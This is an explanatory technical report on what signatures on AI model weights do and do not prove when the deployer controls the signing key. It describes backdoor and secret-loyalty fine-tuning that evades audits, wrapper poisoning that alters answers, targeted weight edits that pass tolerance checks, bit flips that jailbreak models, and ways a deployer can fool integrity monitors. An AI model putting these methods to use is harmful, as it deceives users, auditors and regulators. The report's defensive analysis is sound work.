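# Integrity guarantees for signed model weights when the deployer controls the signing hardware

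## What a signature on model weights promises, and to whom

A trained AI model is stored as a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Smaller ones hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. A saved copy of the whole set is called a checkpoint. Anyone who can write to these files can change how the model behaves, and a person looking through billions of numbers will not spot the change. Developers have therefore begun to sign checkpoints, much as software publishers sign programs. A digital signature lets recipients check that the files are the ones a named party approved.

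The developer trains the model. The deployer, which may also be the developer, runs it on machines the deployer controls. The verifier is whoever needs convincing about what is running, such as a user, an auditor, a regulator or sometimes the developer. Signatures protect a verifier well against strangers who tamper with files in transit, but much less when the deployer also controls the machine that holds the signing key, because the signer and the suspected tamperer may then be the same organisation.

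Suppose a deployer has an approved checkpoint, A, but runs an altered checkpoint, B, and wants its users and auditors to believe it is running A.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), which specifies a US government signature scheme called ML-DSA, requires hash functions to be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. It also requires them to be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output.

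A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a matching public key. Signing takes the signing key and a message and returns a signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns yes or no. For a checkpoint, the message is usually a manifest, a list of the files with a hash of each. The verifier checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files it has, and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest.

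CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, describes a signature as a promise from a model's producer to its consumer. The producer signs a claim that the model has a certain hash. The consumer first decides whether to trust that producer, and only then checks the signature. A valid signature assures the consumer that nobody altered the files between the signing and the check. A website that hosts the model in between can't change it undetected, because any change would break the signature. Google, which released a model-signing library with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, says users can check that an application runs exactly the model its developers created, provided the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

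Both accounts work best for a consumer that downloads the files and hashes them itself. A user of a hosted model receives only text, while the deployer hashes the files on its own hardware. CoSAI also argues that attackers who want to stay hidden must compromise several parties, such as the infrastructure that generates the model and the infrastructure behind the signing keys, but a deployer that runs both doesn't need to compromise anyone else.

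### Why a deployer would run B

One reason is money, since a cheaper model can be sold under an expensive model's name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models through undocumented routes. They tested 24 endpoints with a fingerprinting method that infers a model's identity from its answers to chosen prompts. Eleven failed, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprints give only probabilistic evidence, and the swaps they suggested were of whole models, not altered weights. But the resellers' customers, like the users of B, could not see which model was answering them.

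Covert control is the more serious motive. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a "model swap attack", in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate weights. The poisoned model may have a backdoor, which is a behaviour triggered by certain inputs, or a secret loyalty, which is a disposition to advance one party's interests while hiding the fact. Banerjee and Aarne judged the models of the time incapable of scheming for a principal on their own initiative, but thought that this could change soon. They rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. An executive can probably get a checkpoint signed as well.

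Banerjee and Aarne see signed checkpoints, combined with periodic checks that the served model matches a reference hash, as the most promising defense against swaps. They would prefer to run those checks over a hardware-enforced channel. They worry less about crude tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, because it is easy to detect by comparison with the developer's logged checkpoints and loss curves. This reasoning applies mainly to outside attackers, because a developer under suspicion also keeps the logs.

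A carefully made B is hard to tell from A in conversation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned open Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when a user already held extreme views in that direction, and to behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should trigger it, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger. On everyday chats the outputs barely differed from those of the original models. Auditors using five fixed questioning techniques found nothing until they knew which politician to ask about, and even then no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model. An automated reader of the training data did pick out the poisoned examples, but in the running example the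 deployer holds that data.

### What "unforgeable" means

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, laid down the notion of security that cryptographers still use. Its modern form is a game:

1. Key generation produces a signing key $sk$ and a public key $pk$. The adversary receives $pk$.
2. The adversary submits messages of its choice and receives a valid signature on each. Every request may depend on the answers so far. Let $Q$ be the set of messages it submitted.
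3. The adversary outputs a message $m^*$ and a signature $\sigma^*$. It wins if $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m^*, \sigma^*) = 1$ and $m^* \notin Q$.

A scheme is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack if every efficient adversary's probability of winning is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in the security parameter (roughly, the key length).

The game lets the adversary request signatures on messages of its choice. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted signatures to stay secure even for a signer such as a notary, who signs more or less whatever documents people bring. The condition $m^* \notin Q$ rules out messages the adversary has already had signed. Without it, the adversary could win at once by requesting a signature and submitting it as the forgery.

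That condition settles the case of A and B, whose manifests are $M_A$ and $M_B$. The deployer submits $M_B$ to the machine that holds the key and receives a valid signature. Now $M_B \in Q$, so the deployer has forged nothing and the scheme has worked as designed. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly say that obtaining a signature from the real signer is no more a forgery than passing around an authentic handwritten one.

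A stronger definition does not help. NIST expects ML-DSA to meet one in which the adversary cannot produce even a second signature on a message the signer has already signed, but the signature on $M_B$ came from the genuine signing algorithm with the genuine key. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the body that standardises internet protocols, states the guarantee for an adversary without the signing key, whereas the deployer has the key or can at least use it.

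The game also begins with honest key generation, and a deployer that makes its own key can cheat there. Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021), in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*, study what can go wrong. With ECDSA, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves, a malicious signer can make one signature that is valid for two messages. An ECDSA signature is a pair $(r, s)$, where $r$ derives from the horizontal coordinate of a point on the curve, and a point and its mirror image share that coordinate. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the hashes of the two manifests. The deployer picks a random point, which fixes $r$, and sets its signing key to

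$$d = -\frac{h_A + h_B}{2r}$$

modulo the order of the curve's group. A single signature then verifies for both manifests, so the deployer can show $M_A$ to the auditor and $M_B$ to someone else. Anyone who sees both can compute the key from the same formula, which means that the trick lasts only while nobody compares. Cremers and colleagues give a general repair: hash the message together with the public key, sign that hash, and attach it to the signature. They also prove that CRYSTALS-Dilithium, the design from which NIST derived ML-DSA, already binds each signature to one message.

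A better scheme is worth having, but the deployer can more simply publish the genuine signature on A and load B unsigned.

### What holds even against the signer

If the verifier already has the hash of A, nobody, not even the signer, can produce different weights with the same hash. A hash function uses no secret, so controlling the signing machine doesn't make the function easier to attack.

Collision resistance also protects against a deployer that trains both checkpoints itself, planning to get A approved and later substitute B under the same hash. It means that no efficient algorithm can output distinct $x$ and $x'$ with $H(x) = H(x')$, except with negligible probability, even when it can choose both. For a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256, a generic search for such a pair takes about $2^{128}$ evaluations, far more than any computer can perform.

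The guarantee is useful only if two conditions hold, and the mathematics ensures neither. First, the hash must reach the verifier by a route the deployer cannot alter, such as directly from the body that approved A. Second, someone the verifier trusts must hash the bytes the running model uses, because a deployer that keeps A on disk for inspections and B in processor memory will pass every test of the disk.

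Signatures also have some value as evidence after the fact. NIST lists non-repudiation among their uses, meaning that the holder of a signed message can show a third party that the named signatory produced it. If an auditor obtains the signed manifest of B, the deployer cannot easily disown it. CoSAI relies on this accountability and expects consumers to withdraw trust from a producer that makes a false claim. A deployer can avoid that risk by never releasing $M_B$.

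### Four claims a verifier may want

People who ask whether a model is "verified" may mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is different.

| The verifier's question | How the deployer could mislead | What can bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who endorsed these bytes? | It has B signed without the approving party's knowledge | A signature, if someone other than the deployer governs the key |
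| Did everyone see the same bytes, and when? | It shows auditors A's manifest and customers B's, or backdates B | A transparency log, a public append-only record of signing events |
| Did these bytes produce this output? | It displays A's signature while B answers | Reports from an enclave, a part of the computer that the processor isolates from the rest; tests from outside |
| Are the weights free of backdoors? | It planted one in A before the approval | Study of the model and its training data |

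A signature fixes which bytes a party approved, but it cannot show whether those bytes contain a backdoor. If the weights had a backdoor when the party approved them, they will still have it when the signature verifies. CoSAI notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

A verifier also cannot always detect a backdoor by examining the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to hide one in a classifier using digital signatures. The altered classifier treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature, and it misbehaves only when the signature is valid. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. This construction is not designed to hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

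*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removed this limit for one class of networks. In its construction, the trainer changes only how it draws the random numbers in the first layer, which compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ values. The resulting distribution over complete sets of weights is within about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of the honest one in total variation distance, so no test can tell the two apart with a greater advantage than that, however much computing power it uses. The trainer keeps a secret vector $\mathbf{z}$ that can be added to any input and leaves the output almost unchanged. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. The trainer's advantage over them in finding such pairs grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$.

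The theorem shows that access to all the weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor. It covers feedforward networks with a frozen random first layer, further constraints on the later layers, and inputs drawn from a bounded range of integers. Today's language models are not built that way, so the theorem does not prove that a chatbot's backdoor can escape every test.

Practical detection has still made progress. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. A verifier should want such scans of A before anyone approves it, but they don't show that A is what runs.

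### What the deployer can do, and where

How much any safeguard is worth depends on how far the deployer can go. Its possible powers, from the commonest to the rarest, are these:

1. Requesting signatures. The deployer, or one employee with the right permissions, can submit $M_B$ and get it signed. Locking the key inside a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key, does not prevent this.
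2. Administering the host's software and firmware. The deployer can replace the program that checks signatures, or let it check A and then load B. No check that runs as an ordinary program on the host survives this.
3. Opening the machine. The deployer can attach equipment to the memory or the circuit board, and so attack enclaves, whose purpose is to withstand a hostile administrator.
4. Enlisting the chip vendor. The vendor certifies the keys with which chips sign statements about the software they run. With its help, the deployer could obtain a certified key outside any real chip and sign whatever statement it liked.

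A deployer can have a later power on this list without having the earlier ones. A firm that rents its servers may be free to request signatures but have no physical access to the hardware, while the cloud company that owns the servers can reach the hardware but may not be free to request signatures. Still, the order roughly reflects how hard each power is to get. The first requires a login, and the last requires the cooperation of one of a few companies or the authority to compel it.

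The deployer has a different mix of these powers in each of three real settings. In the most familiar, a laboratory signs its own checkpoints and serves them to the public, so it is developer, deployer and signer at once. The verifiers are users, auditors and regulators. The laboratory can request any signature, administers its own hosts and, if it owns its data centres, can open the machines. The signature mainly protects the laboratory against thieves, careless staff and rogue employees. Outsiders get the laboratory's own word, in a form that is hard to deny later.

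In other cases, a developer places proprietary weights on a customer's machines, for instance inside a bank or a ministry. The developer keeps its release key, so the customer cannot get B signed as the developer's work, and the classical promise of unforgeability does apply here. The customer can still run B, since it controls the software and the building. The customer may also become a signer, because CoSAI asks anyone who fine-tunes a model, or compresses it by storing its weights at lower precision, to sign the result as a new artifact. That derived checkpoint carries only the customer's signature. The developer, as verifier, also has to rely on statements signed by chips in the customer's racks.

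The hardest setting is one where the inspected party owns its chips. That party might be a company under a regulator's order, or a state under a treaty, that has agreed to run only approved models. The verifier is an inspectorate that may make occasional visits. The inspected party holds the signing key, runs the hosts and can open any machine between visits. A state with its own chip industry may also be able to direct the vendor. The inspectorate can still bring the hash of A, which nobody can match with other weights. But it must then make sure that the bytes it hashes are the ones used to answer queries, on hardware that the inspected party alone has controlled since the last visit.

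## How a checkpoint is signed and what the signature covers

The library that Google released with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer is now the reference tool for a common format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that works on the security of open-source software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes OMS as suitable for models of any type and size, and says any tool may implement it.

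### From files to signature

Suppose the deployer signs A with the reference tool. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) and the project's own documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the process has six steps:

1. The tool hashes every file in the checkpoint's directory, with SHA-256 or a hash function from the BLAKE family. It can split large files into pieces and hash the pieces separately.
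2. It writes each file's path and hash into the manifest, $M_A$.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software. The statement names the kind of claim, here a model signature, and has room for more information, such as a description of the model.
4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in one envelope, in a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
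5. It adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates, and saves the result as a separate file called a bundle. The model's own files stay as they were.
6. To verify the checkpoint, the tool checks the signature in the bundle, hashes the files again, builds a new manifest and compares it with the signed one.

Red Hat signed a small IBM model, Granite 3.2, then deleted its configuration file, and verification failed. One signature over the whole list also prevents someone from combining valid files from different versions, which is possible when files are signed separately. For example, the deployer can't pair A's weights with the configuration of an older release and still match $M_A$.

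The signer can use a bare key, a certificate it issued to itself, a company certificate, or the "keyless" method from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. The keyless method ties a short-lived certificate to a login account and records the signature in a public log. Since version 1.1, the tool also works with keys inside hardware devices. The format doesn't determine who should control the key, so a bundle that the deployer signs with its own key is as well formed as one from the body that approved A. The tool has no default for whose key or identity to expect, so the verifier must specify it. If the verifier accepts whatever public key is in the bundle, it can confirm that someone signed the checkpoint but not who.

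The verifier should also check which files the signer excluded. The tool ignores files belonging to the version-control system git, which is harmless, but signers can exclude other files too. Sigstore's *Releases* says that, as of version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer ignored, and the verifier's tool can skip them automatically. A deployer that signs its own checkpoint could use this option to exclude a configuration file, change the file later and still pass the check. Version 1.1.0 also added an option to ignore files that are in the directory but not in the manifest, which is a risk if the serving software loads them.

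The checking program can also fail. In version 1.0, the command-line scripts could report success after a failed verification and return the exit code for success. An automated pipeline that relied on that exit code would have accepted B in place of A. The project fixed this in version 1.0.1.

### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then verify the signature themselves. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental in *Signature verification*. Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has been adding signatures too. Its upload library signs a model as the user uploads it, and Kaggle's servers verify the signature.

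The Kaggle details come from OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (July 2026), an interview with Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI. Maruseac hopes that frameworks for loading and running models, such as PyTorch, will one day check signatures and refuse to load a model that fails. The project is also working on a second version of the format, which would hold many signed claims about a model, such as its evaluation score or that it is a quantization of another model, in one file. The group has not settled the layout. Its first proposal put each claim on its own line, and Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. A deployer would have a reason to do so if a claim were unfavourable.

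NVIDIA, IBM and Kaggle all sign files for people who download them, which does not help the customers of a hosted service.

### How long it takes to hash two terabytes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. To sign or verify it, a machine has to read and hash every byte. If this is slow, even an honest deployer will be tempted to verify it rarely.

Reported speeds differ widely. An early benchmark by Sigstore, a single run from before version 1.0, timed the verification of a 14-gigabyte model. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, found that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model, took up to 26 seconds on a processor, depending on the hash function. At a constant speed, these results imply the following times for 2 terabytes:

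| Set-up | Reported time | Speed | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore, 2 virtual processors | 14 GB in 122 s | 0.11 GB/s | 4.8 hours |
| Gan and Ghodsi, slowest hash function | 8.6 GB in 26 s | 0.33 GB/s | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors, older method | 14 GB in 11.8 s | 1.2 GB/s | 28 minutes |
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors, 1 GB pieces in parallel | 14 GB in 1.8 s | 7.8 GB/s | 4.3 minutes |

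Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, give rougher figures. They write that a processor can need several minutes for 100 gigabytes, which would mean an hour or more for 2 terabytes. Elsewhere they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which works out to only 12 to 24 minutes for 2 terabytes. A large server that hashes in parallel could probably finish in about five minutes if its storage can deliver nearly 8 gigabytes per second. A server that hashes the files in sequence may need between 15 minutes and nearly two hours.

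Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, can shorten this further. Ordinary SHA-256 works through a file in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. Gan and Ghodsi instead cut the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hash thousands of them at once. They then hash the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. With SHA-256 on an NVIDIA A100, their program hashed GPT2-XL up to 52 times faster than the CPU did.

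Since the processor took at most 26 seconds, the GPU took at most half a second to hash the largest model in the experiment, which was 8.6 gigabytes. At that rate of at least 17 gigabytes per second, one GPU could hash 2 terabytes in under two minutes. A model of that size would occupy dozens of GPUs, and if each hashed its own share, hashing would take seconds. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the size tested and exclude the time to load the weights. A tree hash differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the signer and the verifier must use the same method.

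For an honest deployer, GPU hashing makes it practical to check the model at every load. It also lets the check cover the copy the model will use, because a GPU can hash the weights in its own memory, while a CPU usually hashes the file as it loads from storage. The best version of Gan and Ghodsi's program needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL. However, they assume that whoever runs the check is honest.

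### Templates and configuration outside the signature

A model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. A chat service wraps each question in a template before the model receives it, and may edit the answer before the user sees it. If the signature covers only the weights, the deployer can change the template and the edits without invalidating the signature.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built an attack on this gap. They left the model alone and changed two text files: the wrapper, which is the code that builds prompts and processes answers, and a metadata file with settings. The wrapper alters the model's answer only if two conditions hold:

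$$\big[\mathrm{HMAC}_k(\text{marker}) = a\big] \;\wedge\; \big[\mathrm{SHA256}(N(W)) = h\big]$$

The marker is an innocent-looking piece of text in the wrapper $W$. HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key $k$, which the attacker supplies when the program runs and never publishes. The function $N$ removes comments and extra spaces, so cosmetic edits don't disable the attack. The metadata file contains only $a$ and $h$, which look like ordinary checksums. Someone who scans either file alone sees little suspicious, although a careful reader of the wrapper could find the code that alters answers.

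Arif and colleagues tested fifteen language and vision models, and the two-part condition worked correctly every time. In their main test of five models, the altered text appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs. When they signed the weights but left the wrapper and metadata unsigned, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. They attribute the misses to how each task displayed, parsed or filtered the answers. The percentages therefore matter less than the fact that a signature on the weights cannot stop a change to another file.

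The changes tested were mild, such as an added banner or disclaimer, and scores on most benchmarks hardly moved. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.3%. An auditor comparing benchmark scores would probably notice nothing, yet the same method could change which products a service recommends or how much it appears to trust a source. In the experiment, however, the method reordered recommendations in only 17% of outputs, mostly because the others contained no suitable list.

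Signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks the attack because any change to either file then invalidates the signature. OMS makes this easy, since it treats a model as a directory and can sign any file in it. But the wrapper is often part of the serving software and stored elsewhere. The body that approves A has to decide whether its approval covers the template, the system prompt and the code that edits answers, and then add the files it covers to the manifest. Otherwise the deployer can run the approved weights unchanged and still give its users a different product.

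### Quantized copies

Even a complete signature on checkpoint A may not cover the file that runs. To save memory, many people run a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision, for example about 4 bits each instead of 16. Quantization changes almost all the bytes, so the copy's hash has no visible relation to A's. A deployer can therefore present a different checkpoint, B, as a quantized copy of A, and the signature on A can't be used to check that claim.

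A verifier could settle the matter by quantizing A again and comparing the files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested how often this is possible. They studied GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers with a program called llama.cpp. They describe the quantized file $Q$ as the output of a transformation:

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M;\, E)$$

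A verifier needs five inputs to rebuild $Q$ exactly. $W$ is the full-precision model, and $\theta$ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each part. $C$ is calibration data, a record of which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. $M$ is the tokenizer, the chat template and other non-weight parts. $E$ is the environment: the version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it, the processor type and the arithmetic settings.

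In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Two contained no weight file. For each of the other 198, they checked one file's metadata and the repository's description page for the information needed to rebuild that file. They never found enough information to do so.

This result of zero is partly due to the format, because GGUF has no field for the environment in which a file was made. The full-precision weights and calibration data were available in 148 of the 198 cases, by a generous count. Nineteen description pages named the version of llama.cpp, but none named the compiler, the processor or the arithmetic setting. The result therefore reflects missing records, and someone might still be able to rebuild the files by guessing the missing details.

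To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only what the description pages said, they reproduced one of the eight. They then added two settings that the pages omit:

- The exact recipe. The pages named a standard type, "Q4_K_M", but for some models the publisher had kept certain parts at higher precision. The recipe can be read from the header of the published file.
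- The arithmetic setting, called floating-point contraction. A processor can compute $a \cdot b + c$ in two steps and round twice, or in one fused step and round once, and the results sometimes differ in the last digit.

With both settings, they rebuilt seven of the eight files bit for bit on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers, and five of the eight on arm64, the kind in recent Apple computers. The file that failed on both came from an older version of llama.cpp that was tailored to the processor of the machine that built it. None of the six configurations they tried matched that machine. The other two files that failed on arm64 differed only in blocks of zeros, which the two kinds of processor store differently even though the numbers are equal.

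A last-digit difference matters because of how the format compresses weights. It groups them into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, called a code, which it multiplies by a scale shared across the block. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and this changes stored codes throughout the block. A compiler option turns off the fused step. With that option set, all four file types that Liu and Tsai compared came out identical on both kinds of processor. The option hardly affected quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the option and 10.744 without it, but llama.cpp had not made the option the default by September 2026.

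The calibration data was harder to reproduce. For one model, Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the sample text the publisher had linked, and none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The differences were typically about 5 parts in 100,000, yet they changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tensors (arrays of weights) after quantization. A publisher who wants others to check a quantized file therefore has to supply the calibration data, not just the sample text, and include the data's hash in the signed record.

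### Can a verifier tolerate small differences?

A verifier who can't match the environment exactly might accept a rebuilt file that matches only approximately. Liu and Tsai tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They measured each weight's change in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. Switching the arithmetic setting changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014$\sigma$. Deliberately moving a stored code by one step typically changed the weight by 0.27$\sigma$, about twenty times as much.

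They therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1$\sigma$, in each tensor and in the whole model, and recorded the largest single change. An alarm set just above the honest differences they had seen in the whole-model count caught every case of randomly placed tampering that touched at least 0.2% of the weights. An attacker who stayed just below that level could still make about two million edits.

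A careful attacker needs far fewer. This model scores each candidate for the next token, the next piece of text, with a product of two lists of numbers:

$$\text{score}_t = \langle h, E_t \rangle$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state after reading the prompt, and $E_t$ is the row of stored weights for token $t$. An attacker who knows $h$ can shift every number in $E_t$ slightly in the direction that raises the product, and these small shifts add up. For 95.5% of the numbers stored in this format, one step stays below the 0.1$\sigma$ threshold.

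Liu and Tsai edited one row in this way and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the change. The attack worked on two prompts and failed on a third, "two plus two equals", so it is far from a general backdoor. But it shows that a verifier can't rely on a limit on the size of the differences. One proposal submitted to the IETF would record such limits for each layer of a quantized model, and Liu and Tsai point out that edits of this kind would pass them. Exact rebuilding would catch these edits, because changing even one bit produces a different hash.

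Rebuilding a random sample of the file is no substitute for rebuilding all of it. If the file has $N$ blocks, the deployer altered $m$ of them and the verifier rebuilds $k$ at random, then the probability $P$ of catching an altered block satisfies

$$1 - e^{-km/N} \le P \le \frac{km}{N}$$

A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If the deployer altered 100 of them, the verifier would have to rebuild at least 260,000 blocks, and at most 810,000, for a 95% chance of detecting the change. The fewer blocks the deployer alters, the closer the verifier must come to rebuilding all of them for the same chance.

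### Why signing the quantized copy is not enough

The deployer could also sign the quantized file, but that signature would show only that nobody had changed the file since it was signed, not that it came from A. Whoever quantizes a model can add a backdoor in the process and still sign the result validly, and nothing links the new signature to the one on A. The second version of OMS may allow a signed statement that "this is a quantization of A", but a statement written by the deployer would not help, because there would still be only the deployer's word for it.

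Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a record of all its inputs: the hash of $W$, the recipe, the calibration data, the non-weight parts and the environment. Anyone with those inputs can repeat the quantization and compare hashes. This works even against a deployer that holds the signing key, because the verifier no longer relies on the deployer's statement about where the file came from. If honest rebuilds always produce the same file, one honest rebuilder can expose a substitute.

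Only someone with A can use this method. Outsiders can download A if its weights are open, but if they are secret, only the developer or an auditor with access can rebuild the file. Because the check starts from A, it cannot detect harm already in A. *Mind the Gap* (2025), cited by Liu and Tsai, describes full-precision models that misbehave only after someone quantizes them. An honest rebuild of such a model would reproduce the harmful file exactly. The deployer may also have chosen the calibration data to steer the result, and a hash shows only which data was used.

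The experiments covered llama.cpp, which quantizes on ordinary processors. Other methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run on GPUs, and Liu and Tsai warn that they may not give identical results each time. A verifier may then have to rely on hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Even a perfect match would apply only to the file that the deployer handed over.

### Loading the model

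*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model's signature each time someone uses the model, including when they choose it for deployment. Practice is looser, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* allows users to run the check themselves or trust the site that hosts the model. In the OpenSSF interview, Maruseac describes users who check a model only once, after downloading it, and then store it where nobody can modify it.

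These habits are reasonable for people who want to protect themselves, because they have no interest in fooling their own check. The deployer in the running example wants to fool the check and usually runs it on its own machine, so it can skip the check or run it on A and load B. If PyTorch one day refuses to load models with invalid signatures, the deployer can remove that test, since PyTorch is open source, or sign B with a key that its own copy of PyTorch accepts.

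Weights can also be altered after the check and before they are used. Spoczynski and Melara describe the usual sequence, in which the processor hashes the file and the weights then move to the GPU. An attacker who can alter them on the way, or later in GPU memory, defeats the check without touching the file. The two also list several ways to do this, including software bugs that allow writing to memory and malicious devices that access it directly.

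The change can be very small. Liu and Tsai confirmed their attack on the prompt about "hot" by swapping the altered row into the model and running it, and that row alone changed the answer. They also cite *PrisonBreak* (2024), which reports that flipping at most 25 chosen bits in a model's weights can jailbreak it, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. An outsider would need a hardware fault or a software bug to flip those bits in a running model, but a deployer with administrator rights can write the new values into memory while the files on disk still match $M_A$.

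Repeated checks of the weights in memory would make this harder. Spoczynski and Melara give an example in which a monitor checks a running model every 30 seconds, and GPU hashing could make such frequent checks practical. But the expected hash of A isn't secret, so a deployer who controls the monitor can have it report that hash whatever is in memory. The check can convince an outsider only if the deployer can't change the program that performs it, which is why that program is run inside an enclave.

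## Who can make the signing key sign

To get a valid signature on B's manifest, $M_B$, a deployer must either copy the signing key, which lets it sign anywhere, or use the key where it is stored. Most key-protection products mainly defend against copying, because a thief wants a copy, but a deployer that runs the signing machine seldom needs one.

### A stolen key and a deceived signer

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China broke into email accounts with a stolen Microsoft signing key. The key signed login tokens, which identify the user to a mail server. With its own copy, the group could make tokens that Microsoft's servers accepted as genuine. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that the intruders had reached mailboxes at 22 organisations. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. The company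 intended it only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its checks let the tokens open business and government accounts too. The board found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

The intruders at SolarWinds, whose Orion software many US agencies used to manage their networks, did not need a copy of the signing key. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the malware they put on the company's build server, which watched for MsBuild.exe, the program that compiles source code. According to CrowdStrike's key points, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion*, the malware then replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor. It also had safeguards to stop the build from failing, which might have alerted the developers. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that customers received harmless test code in October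 2019, and that by February 2020 the intruders were inserting the real backdoor, which SolarWinds then signed and shipped. The security firm FireEye, which uncovered the campaign, found the backdoor in a component with SolarWinds' digital signature.

CoSAI mentions SolarWinds as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak, but these accounts of the attack describe a genuine signature on a file that someone had changed before signing. Better key storage would not have prevented that, and it would not prevent a deployer from signing B. If the deployer puts B in the directory from which its release process signs, the process will sign $M_B$ while the key stays in storage. The SolarWinds intruders had to hide this step from the company, but a deployer can order it.

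### Five places to keep a key

The table sets out both powers for the places where a signing key is likely to be.

| Where the key is | Who can copy it | Who can have it sign B |
|---|---|---|
| A file on the build server | Anyone who can read the file or a backup of it | The same people, and anyone who controls the signing job |
| An HSM on the deployer's premises | Nobody, if the device resists attack and no outside copy or backup exists | Anyone with the deployer's credentials for the device |
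| A cloud key service | Not the deployer; perhaps the provider | Any account the deployer authorises |
| An outside party | The outside party, depending on how it stores the key | The outside party, if the deployer deceives or corrupts it |
| Shares held by several parties | Enough holders to rebuild the key, if they pool their shares | The same number of holders, acting together |

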